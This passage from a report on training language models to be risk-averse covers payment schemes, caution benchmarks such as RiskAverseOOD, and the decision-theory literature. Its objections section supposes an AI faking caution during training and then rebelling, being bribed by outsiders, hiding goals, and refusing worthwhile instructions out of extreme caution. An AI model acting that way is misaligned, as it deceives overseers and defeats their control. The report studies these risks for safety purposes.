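where u is the target utility function and β is a positive constant. The table shows the result for a = 0.01 and β = 0.2, for a model that starts with nothing.

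| Total reward | Utility | Money held | Payment for the latest unit of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | $22.31 | $22.31 |
| 2 | 0.4 | $51.08 | $28.77 |
| 3 | 0.6 | $91.63 | $40.55 |
| 4 | 0.8 | $160.94 | $69.31 |

A fifth unit would require an infinite payment, so developers have to cap the total reward or lower β. Negative rewards become fines.

Suppose one policy earns a reward of 2 for certain and another earns 4 or 0 with equal probability. Standard training treats them as equally good. In money, the first earns $51.08 for certain and the second is a gamble with a mean of $80.47, and an agent that is indifferent between them has exactly the intended risk aversion. Policies with higher expected reward always have higher expected utility of money, and the developers do not need to know any probabilities. The same method works for other increasing utility functions but not for CVaR,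 which is not an expected utility.

The method cannot teach caution when the total reward can take only two values, as with CVaR on right-or-wrong answers. Forethought replies that most training also includes penalties for long answers or similar adjustments, and that developers could let the model bet on its own success.

A more serious doubt is whether the model learns to value money in the intended way. Its reward does not depend on whether it cares about the payments, so a model that ignores them can score just as well as one that values them as intended. The proof shows that caution about money is compatible with high reward, but not that training produces such caution. Experiments so far have not tested this, because they used hypothetical gambles.

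### The RiskAverseOOD experiment

Developers cannot safely train a model on real opportunities to take over, so the risk aversion they train at low stakes has to carry over to very high stakes. For their experiments on Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, RiskAverseOOD, that measures how far risk aversion carries over. "OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning situations unlike those in training.

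The training gambles have prizes of up to $100. The researchers used gambles of up to $1 million to tune their methods, then tested the models on prizes of up to $10 million and on astronomical ones. Because the largest prizes far exceed the world economy, the researchers included a note instructing the model to read the dollar figures as quantities of resources. For example, $10⁷⁰ stands for 10⁶⁰ times what $10 billion can buy today. The stakes grow by 98 orders of magnitude from training to the final test.

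One of the medium-stakes questions appears in a follow-up study by Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. The model has to imagine that it is an artificial agent with $70,000 in the bank and that its creators are offering it a prize for finishing a mathematics task. It can choose between

- an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000;
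- a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000.

The second option is better by about $665,000 on average, but the target agent takes the first. At a = 0.01, losing $70,000 is so bad that the size of the possible gain hardly matters, so the agent compares the chances of that loss, 14% and 22%. A model could get the question right with the rule "choose the option less likely to end badly". A CVaR maximiser with a level of 0.2 would also get it right, since it would score the options at −$40,600 and −$70,000. Correct answers to such questions are evidence of caution, but not of an exponential utility function. Separate questions include an option that only an excessively cautious agent would choose, which helps identify models that have merely learned to avoid risk.

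Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of changing the model's choices. One of these, activation steering, adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity while the model runs and involves no fine-tuning.

| Method | Material | Cautious choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1,000 worked answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | the same, but with exact ties for the best option in 300 questions | about 70% |
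| Direct preference optimisation | 600 pairs, each with the target answer and the risk-neutral one | 52% |
| Activation steering | a vector for risk aversion | 39% |

The researchers found similar effects in smaller and larger Qwen3 models, Gemma-3-12B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The caution partly carried over to choices about computing time, lives saved and a user's money. In an earlier workshop abstract, Zhang and colleagues reported rates of 65%, 67% and 46% for the three training methods and said that steering worked poorly on Qwen, so small differences between methods deserve little weight.

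They also trained a reward model, which scored the risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6% of comparisons, though recognising a good answer is easier than producing one.

Even the best rate of cautious choices, about 70%, is far too low for the intended use. A model that chose independently each time at that rate would have less than a 3% chance of choosing cautiously ten times in a row. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the caution is not yet consistent enough for a reliable failsafe.

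### Changing the form of the question

A model may have learned to respond to the familiar form of a question about a gamble, which can stay the same while every number in the gamble grows. Dhoot and colleagues tested this possibility on four newer models, two Qwen and two Gemma. They applied supervised fine-tuning, tie training and preference optimisation as before, and compared these methods with character training.

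Character training used short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse agent, which included the exponential utility function. The model responded to 960 open-ended situations, such as planning a budget or handling an emergency. Training moved its word choices towards those of a teacher, a frozen copy of the same model with the description in its prompt. The benchmark offers two options with numerical probabilities, but none of these training situations did.

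The researchers then tested versions in which the decision was part of a larger task, the model had to act by calling a software tool, or words such as "likely" replaced the numbers. In another version, the model had to divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu. For both Qwen models, the best character-trained version made the target choice at least 90% of the time across these tests, compared with 46–57% for the models trained on the benchmark's own format. Without a menu, the benchmark-trained models often answered in their training template and put the whole budget on the gamble.

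This suggests that some of the caution in the original experiment reflects the type of question rather than the model's preferences. The advantage of character training is less certain. On both Gemma models, benchmark training did as well or better, and the Qwen comparison uses the best of twelve character descriptions, which favors character training. The character-trained Gemma-4-31B learned to avoid risk, but it was too cautious on every question close to the target agent's point of indifference.

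In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, preference training made models take more risks in financial decisions but had less effect in areas further from the training data.

As a side effect, character training increased all four models' preference for immediate rewards over later ones. This matters for the payment scheme because Forethought wants to pay for work that is hard to judge, such as alignment research, only once humans can evaluate it. With a five-year wait, the required $394 grows to about $633 if the AI discounts at 10% a year, or about $3,000 at 50%. Even $3,000 is cheap, but the AI would also need to believe that its developers will be around to pay.

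### What hypothetical gambles can show

No model in these experiments won or lost anything. The answers show that a model can work out the cautious choice and will give it when asked about a gamble, but not that it would act the same way if it had money of its own, or that it wants money at all. It may be playing the part of the agent in the question, and a different prompt could lead it to play a different one.

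A real opportunity to take over would also be very different from the test. It would have no stated probabilities, it would probably unfold over many steps, and the model would first have to recognise it as a gamble. The test with software tools is closer to a real opportunity because the model has to carry out its choice, but the money is still imaginary.

Failures in these tests are more informative than successes. If a model gambles even when the question is explicit and the cautious option is obvious, developers have little reason to expect caution when both are harder to recognize. A cheap next step would be to attach small payments to the model's choices and check whether its answers predict what it does with real money, though this would not show how it behaves when far more is at stake.

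### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that the caution may not generalise to a real takeover. Forethought accepts that every alignment method faces this problem, but argues that risk aversion is an unusually broad target. The AI need not follow any particular utility function, as long as it generally prefers modest pay to a less likely successful takeover. Developers can also keep raising the stakes in tests and watch for a decline in caution. Caution need not decline, since *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that four frontier models became more cautious as hypothetical stakes rose to $10 million. The target may well be broad, but the Qwen results suggest that caution generalises less easily to new kinds of situations than to larger stakes.

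An AI that already has ambitious goals and understands that it is in training might also fake caution, choosing safe options until its developers deploy it and then rebelling. Forethought concedes that risk-aversion training would probably fail against such an AI, but argues that risk aversion is simple enough to teach before an AI develops long-term goals or much understanding of its situation. In one 2025 experiment, a single pass over 32 examples made GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. Once an AI is cautious, developers can pay it to reveal any goals it is hiding.

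This reply depends on the order in which an AI learns things. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about AI training before fine-tuning begins, so developers may have to start training for caution very early. If 32 examples are enough to make a model cautious, a few examples may also be enough to undo that, and later capabilities training could make the model less cautious.

Others worry that a cautious AI would refuse to take useful risks. Forethought answers that the AI would be cautious only about its own resources. A hedge fund trader can likewise be cautious with personal savings but take risks with the fund's money to earn a bonus. This answer holds if the AI cares about the outside world only because it affects the AI's pay. If the AI is also risk-averse about human welfare, exponential utility makes its choices extreme. At a = 0.01, with welfare measured in the same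 units as dollars, it would give up an almost certain gain of any size to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of losing 2,000 units. It might refuse an instruction that was plainly worth the risk, or do something far worse to rule out a catastrophe.

A tail criterion is more sensible here. CVaR at 0.05 multiplies the probability of a bad outcome by at most 20, so that same remote chance would lower the agent's valuation by only a tiny fraction of one unit. Exponential utility is bounded above but not below, so it gives almost no extra value to enormous gains but extreme weight to enormous losses.

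Forethought points out that payment helps even in this case, because the AI can use its pay to make a catastrophe slightly less bad. Under exponential utility, an extra $394 removes 98% of the disutility of any loss, however large. If the AI is 90% sure it could receive and spend its pay in a catastrophe, it will obey instructions that raise the risk of one up to about tenfold. But if the initial risk is tiny, an instruction could raise it a thousandfold, and the AI would need to be more than 99.9% sure to obey. Forethought therefore advises against combining CARA with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare, and prefers AI systems that follow instructions within fixed limits.

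If small payments can steer an AI, outsiders could try to bribe it. The counterargument is that a risk-averse AI chooses between offers by how credible they are, not how large. An AI that thinks its developers are 51% likely to pay it $394 will turn down a 50% chance of getting the universe from anyone else. Developers can become more credible by keeping their promises, and a stranger's offer might be a test.

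The same arithmetic favors an outsider if the AI trusts them more than it trusts the developers. If the AI gave a stranger a 52% chance of paying and the developers a 51% chance, the stranger's offer of $396 would beat any amount the developers could promise. Because the AI is risk-averse, the less trusted side can't win by outbidding the other, so the AI's loyalty depends on whose word it trusts more. A developer that routinely makes fake offers in tests would therefore weaken its own position.

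## Observed choices of people and language models under risk

Developers who want an AI system to treat risk as people do can study the choices between gambles that economists have recorded since the 1950s. Many of these choices violate the independence axiom. Some violations may be mistakes that people would correct on reflection, while others may express what they really want. Researchers now give language models similar gambles, but the models may just repeat answers from their training text.

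### Allais's choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two choices involving very large prizes. Each option is equivalent to drawing one of 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of francs.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C, but no utility function permits both. If u(0) = 0, preferring A to B means

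u(100) > 0.10 · u(500) + 0.89 · u(100), or 0.11 · u(100) > 0.10 · u(500),

while preferring D to C means 0.10 · u(500) > 0.11 · u(100).

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Independence therefore requires the agent to ignore them. On the other eleven tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D.

Rank-dependent utility can accommodate the pattern. With u(x) = √x and r(p) = p², A scores 10 and B scores 9.92, while D scores 0.22 and C scores 0.12. Raising a chance from 99% to 100% has a weight of 0.02, while raising it from 10% to 11% has a weight of 0.002.

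Neither a CVaR maximiser nor a quantile maximiser ever strictly prefers both A and D, as Allais's choices require. A CVaR maximiser prefers A to B only at levels below 0.9025, and D to C only at levels above 0.9025. At levels below 0.89 it violates independence in another way, by preferring A to B while being indifferent between C and D. Allais's choices are therefore evidence that people weight probabilities, but they don't suggest that people use a tail criterion.

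### Reversals and random errors

In a 1979 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80% of subjects preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. But 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000, although this is the same choice with both chances of winning divided by four. Economists call this reversal the common ratio effect, and Allais's reversal the common consequence effect.

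A large replication in 2020 confirmed the patterns that Kahneman and Tversky found. However, *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that such choices do not by themselves show which axiom people violate. The philosopher Isaac Levi, for instance, took Allais's pattern to mean that people lack a complete ordering of the options, not that they violate independence.

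Another possibility is that describing the outcome as "nothing" leaves out what the person gave up. Someone who gambles on the 80% chance and loses has given up a certain 3,000, whereas someone who loses with the 20% chance would probably have won nothing anyway. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) includes in each outcome what the agent would have received from the other option, and shows that the common pattern then satisfies independence. But the axiom then rules out much less, because lotteries with the same payoffs no longer count as the same.

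Some reversals may also be random errors. Suppose an expected utility maximiser gives the sure 3,000 a utility of 0.85 and the 80% chance of 4,000 an expected utility of 0.80. In the scaled-down choice, the gap of 0.05 shrinks to 0.0125. If errors are typically the same size in both choices, the agent might choose the 3,000 option 84% of the time in the first and 60% of the time in the second. It would then produce the common ratio pattern about a third of the time and the opposite pattern only a tenth of the time, even though its underlying values are consistent with expected utility.

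McGranaghan, Nielsen and others argued in 2024 that this bias undermines the usual experiments. They asked people to value the gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic common ratio effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations have a worse problem, because under similar assumptions about errors almost any pattern of average valuations is compatible with expected utility. They prefer a stricter test of choices, which counts a reversal only if people choose the safer option more than half the time in the first choice and less than half the time in the second. By this test, the error-prone agent above still counts as an expected utility maximiser, but Kahneman and Tversky's subjects, who chose the safer option 80% of the time in the first choice and 35% in the second,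 do not.

Of 143 earlier experiments, 78% reported evidence consistent with the common ratio effect. Under the stricter test, 41% show the effect and 7% show the reverse. In the data of McGranaghan and others, 10% show the effect and 10% show the reverse. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute much of this difference to the choice of prizes and probabilities, since earlier researchers mostly used numbers from a narrow range. The effect therefore seems real for gambles like Kahneman and Tversky's, but it is not a general rule of how people choose.

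### Prospect theory and small bets

Kahneman and Tversky explained these choices with prospect theory, whose reference point is usually a person's current position. In the 1992 version, the value of an outcome x, measured from that point, is

- x^0.88 if x is a gain;
- −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 if x is a loss.

The exponent and the factor of 2.25, which measures loss aversion, are the human estimates that *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses as benchmarks. Probabilities also pass through a weighting function, which for gains is

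w(p) = p^φ / (p^φ + (1 − p)^φ)^(1/φ), with φ = 0.61.

Under this function, a 1% chance has a weight of 5.5%, an 80% chance has a weight of 61%, and a certain outcome has a weight of 100%.

This explains the common ratio effect. A prize of 4,000 has 1.29 times the value of a prize of 3,000. Going from an 80% chance to certainty multiplies the weight by 1.65, which is more than enough to make up for the smaller prize, but going from 20% to 25% multiplies it by only 1.11, which is not enough. The same parameters do not fit Allais's original choices, because they favour B over A. To fit those choices, the value of money would have to level off much faster between 100 and 500 million francs.

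The 1979 version of prospect theory weighted each outcome's probability separately, which can make an agent choose an obviously worse lottery. For example, ten prizes from $90 to $99, each with a 1% chance, have weights that add up to 0.55, while a single 10% chance of $100 has a weight of 0.19, so the agent would prefer the smaller prizes. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) explains that the 1992 version solves this problem by applying the weighting function to cumulative probabilities, as rank-dependent utility does.

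The reference point helps explain why people are cautious about small bets. Suppose a person would turn down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, no matter how wealthy they were. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if this person maximises the expected value of a concave utility function over total wealth, the refusal has absurd consequences. A simplified version of his argument follows.

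1. The refusal means that gaining $110 adds less utility than losing $100 takes away. Because utility is concave, a dollar at wealth w + 110 is then worth less than 10/11 of a dollar at wealth w − 100.
2. So each additional $210 of wealth reduces the value of a further dollar by at least one eleventh. If a dollar is worth m at current wealth, unlimited riches can add at most 210m · (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310m.
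3. In the other direction, each $210 lost raises the value of a dollar by at least a tenth. Losing $1,640 therefore costs more than 2,310m.

The person must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,640 or winning any sum, however large. Rabin's more careful calculation lowers the $1,640 to $1,000. Many people turn down the small bet, but hardly anyone would turn down an even chance of losing $1,640 or winning a billion dollars.

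Prospect theory avoids this result because the refusal comes from the extra weight it gives to losses. Rank-dependent utility with u(x) = x and r(p) = p² also avoids it, since an agent with these preferences refuses the small bet but would risk $1,000 on an even chance of winning more than $3,000. But a person who values changes in wealth instead of total wealth and counts losses double also avoids it while still averaging over probabilities, so Rabin's proof doesn't show that independence is the assumption at fault.

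Forethought wants exponential utility to make an AI system refuse a modest risk however large the possible gain. Rabin considers such refusal absurd in a person, so observed human caution is poor support for this target. It has to be justified by its safety benefits.

### Whether violations survive reflection

Leonard Savage, a founder of modern expected utility theory, made the same choices as most people when he first saw Allais's problem. He then laid the options out as numbered tickets, changed his mind, and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Experiments can test whether other people would agree with him.

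In early experiments, researchers gave subjects arguments about their choices. When Paul Slovic and Tversky did this in 1974, few subjects changed their answers. But subjects in such studies may change an answer because an expert seems to disapprove of it, and the researchers didn't ask whether subjects wanted to follow the axiom in general.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked whether people want their choices to follow the axioms. In the main experiment, 110 people, mostly students, saw six axioms as rules about coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose themselves, knowing that the decision could determine their payment. They also saw the opposite of each axiom. The opposite of independence, for example, requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer the mixture containing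 B to the one containing A. A subject who likes rules in general, or who wants to please the experimenter, would adopt these opposite rules too.

The subjects then chose between lotteries in 33 questions, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because they tend to produce violations. Finally, whenever a subject's choices broke a rule the subject had adopted, the screen showed the conflict. The subject could drop the rule, change the choices, do both or leave everything as it was.

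In the laboratory, 83% of subjects adopted independence and 14% adopted its opposite. Of those who adopted independence, 75% later violated it at least once. The table shows how subjects dealt with each conflict and includes results from an online version with 500 participants.

| Rule | Number of conflicts | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Other changes |
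|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms, laboratory | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

The result for all six axioms suggests that people often regard their violations as mistakes, but much of that result comes from axioms other than independence. For instance, subjects changed their choices in 79% of conflicts with the rule that one should choose the same way every time, but in only about a third of conflicts with independence.

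The online results make even that third hard to interpret. Participants were just as likely to change their choices to fit the opposite of independence as to fit independence. Some may therefore have revised their choices out of a habit of deferring to any rule they had already accepted. The adoption rates are better evidence that people find independence appealing, since 75% of online participants adopted it and 25% adopted its opposite.

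More reflective people did not favor the independence axiom more often. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave the online participants a test of whether they resist tempting wrong answers. Among those with below-average scores, 36% changed their choices to fit the axiom and 17% dropped it. Among those with above-average scores, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped the axiom.

The conflicts that subjects left unresolved are hard to interpret. Some subjects were probably tired, and others may have wanted to keep both the rule and the exception. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that they can't reliably separate rejecting a rule from failing to understand it, and subjects revised least for the three axioms that involve probabilities or mixtures. Nobody presented subjects with an argument against independence, so the experiment can't show which choices they would keep after hearing both sides. It supports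 treating a minority of violations as mistakes, as Savage treated his own, but doesn't settle whether the rest were mistakes too.

### Inferring a language model's attitude to risk

With language models, researchers usually offer many pairs of lotteries and assume that the model chooses R over S with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β[V(R) − V(S)])),

where V is the value of a lottery under some theory and β measures how reliably the model picks the better option. They then look for the parameters of V that best predict the choices. Others look for the certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the model treats as equal to a lottery. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) gives the rank-dependent formula for a lottery that pays a high prize with probability p and a low prize otherwise:

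certainty equivalent = u⁻¹( w(p) · u(high) + [1 − w(p)] · u(low) ).

If a curved w predicts new choices better than w(p) = p, that is evidence of a departure from expected utility.

A test that offers only gambles between a prize and nothing can fail to distinguish curved utility from probability weighting. Suppose a model values Risky, the even chance of $100 or nothing, at $40. This fits expected utility with u(x) = x^0.757, and it also fits linear utility with w(p) = p^1.32. Both theories give the same value to every gamble that pays a prize or nothing, such as $4.77 for a 10% chance of $100. They give different values when the lower prize is above zero. An even chance of $100 or $50 is worth $74 under the first and $70 under the second.

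*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) includes fourteen questions that can distinguish a cautious model from one that maximises expected value. Each question offers two options. The first pays $40 with probability 30% and $10 otherwise. The second pays $5 with probability 90% and otherwise a prize that rises from $68 to $1,700 over the fourteen questions. A model that maximises expected value switches to the second option when the prize reaches $150, and a cautious one switches later. But the prompt forbids reasoning, so the answers are the model's immediate responses and may differ from what it would choose after working through the numbers.

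### Prompts, personas and post-training

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* applied such methods to six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models first answered a 13-item questionnaire that financial planners use, on which a higher score means more willingness to take risks. They answered it with a neutral prompt, with one that encouraged risk and with one that encouraged caution. They then chose between random pairs of lotteries, and the researchers tried a wide range of utility functions to explain these choices. The last column gives the share of new choices that the best function predicted correctly, where guessing would get half right.

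| Model | Neutral prompt | Risk-taking prompt | Cautious prompt | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 | 60% |

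The two "Instruct" models, which were trained to follow instructions, are the most predictable, but their scores also change the most between prompts. Instruction training therefore seems to make a model more consistent within one prompt without giving it an attitude to risk that holds across prompts.

The best-fitting utility functions came from different families and were often not concave. The main comparison includes prospect theory's value function but no rank-dependent weighting of probabilities. The poor fit for some models could therefore come from violations of independence or from erratic answers, and the accuracies don't show which.

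Further training had a larger and more precise effect than prompting. After preference optimisation towards a chosen utility function, the models' choices matched that function in 85–98% of new cases, whereas putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt brought no improvement. Training worked for every target function, including cautious, risk-seeking and prospect-theoretic ones, which suggests that the models' original attitudes to risk did little to hinder it.

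An adviser might instead want a model to predict a particular client's attitude to risk. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested this with 400 invented people, half men and half women. Llama3-8B-Instruct classified 44% of the men and 4% of the women as risk-loving. When it had to invest $10 for each person, it put an average of $6.33 into shares for the men and $5.11 for the women.

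The difference between men and women disappeared when the model role-played each person and compared lotteries with sure sums. The fitted exponent for gains was 1.22 for both sexes, and loss aversion was 0.52 for men and 0.49 for women. Loss aversion below 1 means that losses count for less than equal gains, the reverse of the human pattern. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct was almost exactly risk-neutral, with loss aversion close to 1. The prompt stated the expected value of each lottery, which may have encouraged this.

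The models thus reproduced generalisations about men and women when a question prompted them, but did not apply them to the lotteries. Liu and colleagues report that preference optimisation improved the match between personas and choices. But the training labels came from the same classification step, in which Llama3-8B-Instruct had classified 94.5% of the women as risk-averse. Better agreement with those labels may mean that the model stereotypes more strongly, and does not show that it predicts real clients better.

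### Tests of the axioms on newer models

More recent models that reason before answering mostly follow expected value. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) tested nine models, including gpt-5.2, grok-4.3 and gemini-3-flash. Five of them took the gamble in 94–99.9% of trials where it had the higher expected value and in at most 10% of trials where it had the lower. Estimates of loss aversion ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 across the models, well below the human benchmark of 2.25.

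Even so, versions of prospect theory best predicted the choices of eight of the nine language models, partly because the models preferred the sure option when expected values were equal. Slightly concave utility would also favour the sure option in a tie, so this preference alone doesn't violate independence. A curved probability weighting function would violate it, but a good overall fit doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the weighting.

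Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested independence directly by asking models to compare two lotteries before and after mixing each with the same third one. Models satisfied independence more often when they could reason first. But in the sample question, the model is told to maximise its monetary gain by choosing between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first option is at least as good whichever way the draw goes, so someone who makes Allais's choices would also answer correctly. Questions of this kind therefore detect confusion but do not test the disputed violations.

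The word "independence" can also mislead, because it names more than one axiom. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that the axiom its models respected least was independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that adding or removing an option shouldn't change how an agent ranks the others. A model can violate that axiom and still choose by expected utility in every pair of lotteries.

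Common-ratio and common-consequence choices would settle the matter, but there is little evidence from them on 2026 models. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), a study of aligning AI with human preferences, gave such choices to human subjects. A tester would learn little from Kahneman and Tversky's original numbers about a model that follows expected value. The 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 3,200 on average, more than the certain 3,000, so the model would take the larger prize in both choices. The tester would have to adjust the prizes until the model was close to indifferent, because probability weighting could change its choice only there.

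Influences other than risk attitude are strongest when the chooser is nearly indifferent between the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that some models pick an option by its label when the options are nearly identical. A tester who always listed the safer lottery first could mistake this habit for an attitude to risk.

One advantage of testing models instead of people is that a researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times, without it remembering earlier answers, and measure directly how often it chooses each option. The strict test that Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend would then apply to a single model, whereas most human data mix individuals' errors with differences between people.

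### Preferences or copied answers

A preference should at least survive changes that have nothing to do with the gamble. The tendency of recent reasoning models to follow expected value is fairly robust to such changes, at least for small hypothetical sums. When Tak and colleagues varied the wording, the order of the options and the amounts, the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B still switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble once the gamble had the higher expected value. Several models that answered without reasoning hardly responded to the difference in expected value.

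Language models' departures from expected value are much less stable than people's. A prompt that described mild fear made Qwen3-4B refuse every gamble, while one that described anger made it accept gambles with a lower expected value than the sure sum. Mood also affects people's choices, but a single adjective rarely makes someone who maximises expected value refuse every bet.

Most of the models that Tak and colleagues tested nearly always preferred an urn with equal numbers of winning and losing balls to one with unknown proportions. This doesn't establish a violation of expected utility, since the models may have expected fewer winning balls in the unknown urn. A tester would also have to offer the prize for drawing the other colour and see whether the models still avoided that urn.

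The models' written reasoning is another reason to doubt that their choices reflect preferences. One Qwen3 model, asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, wrote that it had no preferences and could not receive money. It concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then answered $30. It seems to have guessed what the question was for and answered accordingly. Such guesses can produce very regular choices, so regularity alone doesn't show that a model cares about the outcome.

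Language models have also been trained on text about these experiments. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) covers older models. On a question about diminishing sensitivity, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the typical human answer every time, and Llama 3 70B never did. People's answers are divided, so a model that always gives the majority answer resembles a textbook's summary of the experiment more than it resembles the subjects.

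Copying could equally produce rational answers. Textbooks that describe Allais's choices usually also explain expected value, and a model trained to solve mathematics problems is likely to calculate it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes how developers can also train directly against violations of the axioms without deciding which utility function the model should have. It cites evidence that later generations of models depart less from rational choice. That trend may show only that developers reward correct calculations, and it does not establish whether the models have acquired preferences of their own.

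Changing a familiar problem can help show whether a language model is evaluating it or copying what people say. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) does this with the St. Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected prize is infinite, yet people offer only modest sums to play, and a model may offer a modest sum for either reason.

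The same approach would work for independence. Two of the four pairs of probabilities in *Should I State or Should I Show?* are the same as those used by Allais and by Kahneman and Tversky, so a model could recognise them. A better test would use unfamiliar probabilities, embed the gambles in ordinary tasks such as choosing a supplier, and reverse the order of the options. A model that made Allais's choices only when given Allais's numbers would probably be reproducing memorised answers.

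## Philosophical arguments on whether departing from expected utility is a mistake

Many people violate the independence axiom, and some stand by their choices after seeing the conflict. That doesn't settle whether they are right. The best-known argument that they are wrong is that a trader who knows their preferences could get them to pay for nothing.

### Paying twice for the same option

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent worse off whatever happens. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. A dean charges him $20 for each swap, from A to C, C to B and B to A, so he ends up with contract A again and is $60 poorer.

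The trader also needs a chance event to exploit a violation of independence. In the coin task, heads pays $1,000 and tails leads to Safe (a sure $40) or Risky (an even chance of $100 or $0). Suppose an agent that maximises CVaR at 0.5 has committed to Safe.

1. Before the toss, a trader offers to replace Safe with Risky for $1. The agent's CVaR is 40 if it refuses and 49 if it accepts, so it accepts.
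2. If the coin lands tails, the trader offers to swap Risky back for Safe for another $1. The agent's CVaR is now −1 if it refuses and 38 if it accepts, so it accepts again.

The agent ends up with $999 instead of $1,000 after heads, and $38 instead of $40 after tails. The trader could have charged almost $10 for the first swap and almost $40 for the second. An agent with rank-dependent utility, where u(x) = x and r(p) = p², is only slightly exploitable here, because it values the plan to take Safe at 280 and the plan to take Risky at 281.25, and so would pay at most $1.25 for the first swap.

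An expected utility maximiser never makes both trades. If it accepts the first, it must prefer Risky minus a dollar to a sure $40, so it has no reason to pay for Safe after tails.

### Foreseeing the second trade

An agent that knows the whole scheme can avoid losing money by refusing the first trade, because it sees that if it buys Risky, it will buy Safe back after tails. Gustafsson accepts this reply to the simple version. He also insists that the agent must know the scheme in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more is not a sign of irrationality. He then describes a different arrangement in which the agent loses money because of its foresight.

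In his arrangement for the coin task, the agent already holds Risky and knows that after tails someone will offer to exchange it for Safe at no charge. Before the toss, the trader offers to cancel that exchange for $5. The agent predicts that it would accept the exchange, so keeping the offer open has a CVaR of only 40, while cancelling it has a CVaR of 45. The agent therefore pays. If it had refused both offers, it would have kept Risky and been $5 richer in every case.

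This argument requires few assumptions about how the agent views its own future. The agent has no choices left after it pays, so the argument does not depend on what a rational agent would expect of itself after an irrational move.

Rachael Briggs raises a similar case in which the agent turns down free information. Suppose the trader offers the agent $1 to look at the coin before choosing. If it looks, it will choose Safe after tails, which gives a CVaR of 41. If it commits to Risky without looking, its CVaR is 50, so it refuses both the dollar and the information. It could have taken the dollar, looked, and chosen Risky anyway, for a CVaR of 51.

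Buchak (2015), in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, agrees that it is irrational to choose a dominated plan, meaning one that is worse in every case than another available plan. But she denies that the better plan is available to an agent that treats its later choices as fixed. On one view of agency, a person is a series of momentary selves, and an earlier self can no more choose for a later self than for a stranger. Two strangers who each act sensibly can reach a result that both regret without either being irrational. On the other view, a single agent extends through time and can choose a whole plan, so it should choose the better plan and carry it out. Buchak concedes that anyone who treats later choices as fixed and also rules out dominated plans must reject her theory, but she thinks these two positions do not fit together well.

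An AI system that runs as separate sessions without shared memory resembles a series of momentary selves. Its owner may still object, because the owner loses $5 in every case, no matter which session was responsible.

### Sticking to the plan

Philosophers call the alternative to foresight resolute choice. The agent picks the best plan at the start, which is to take Risky after tails, and carries it out without paying anyone. The earlier account of planning with a running record of the reward showed how a program can do this: it fixes a benchmark of $100 and measures every result against it. It then maximises the expected value of

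u(x) = −max(100 − x, 0).

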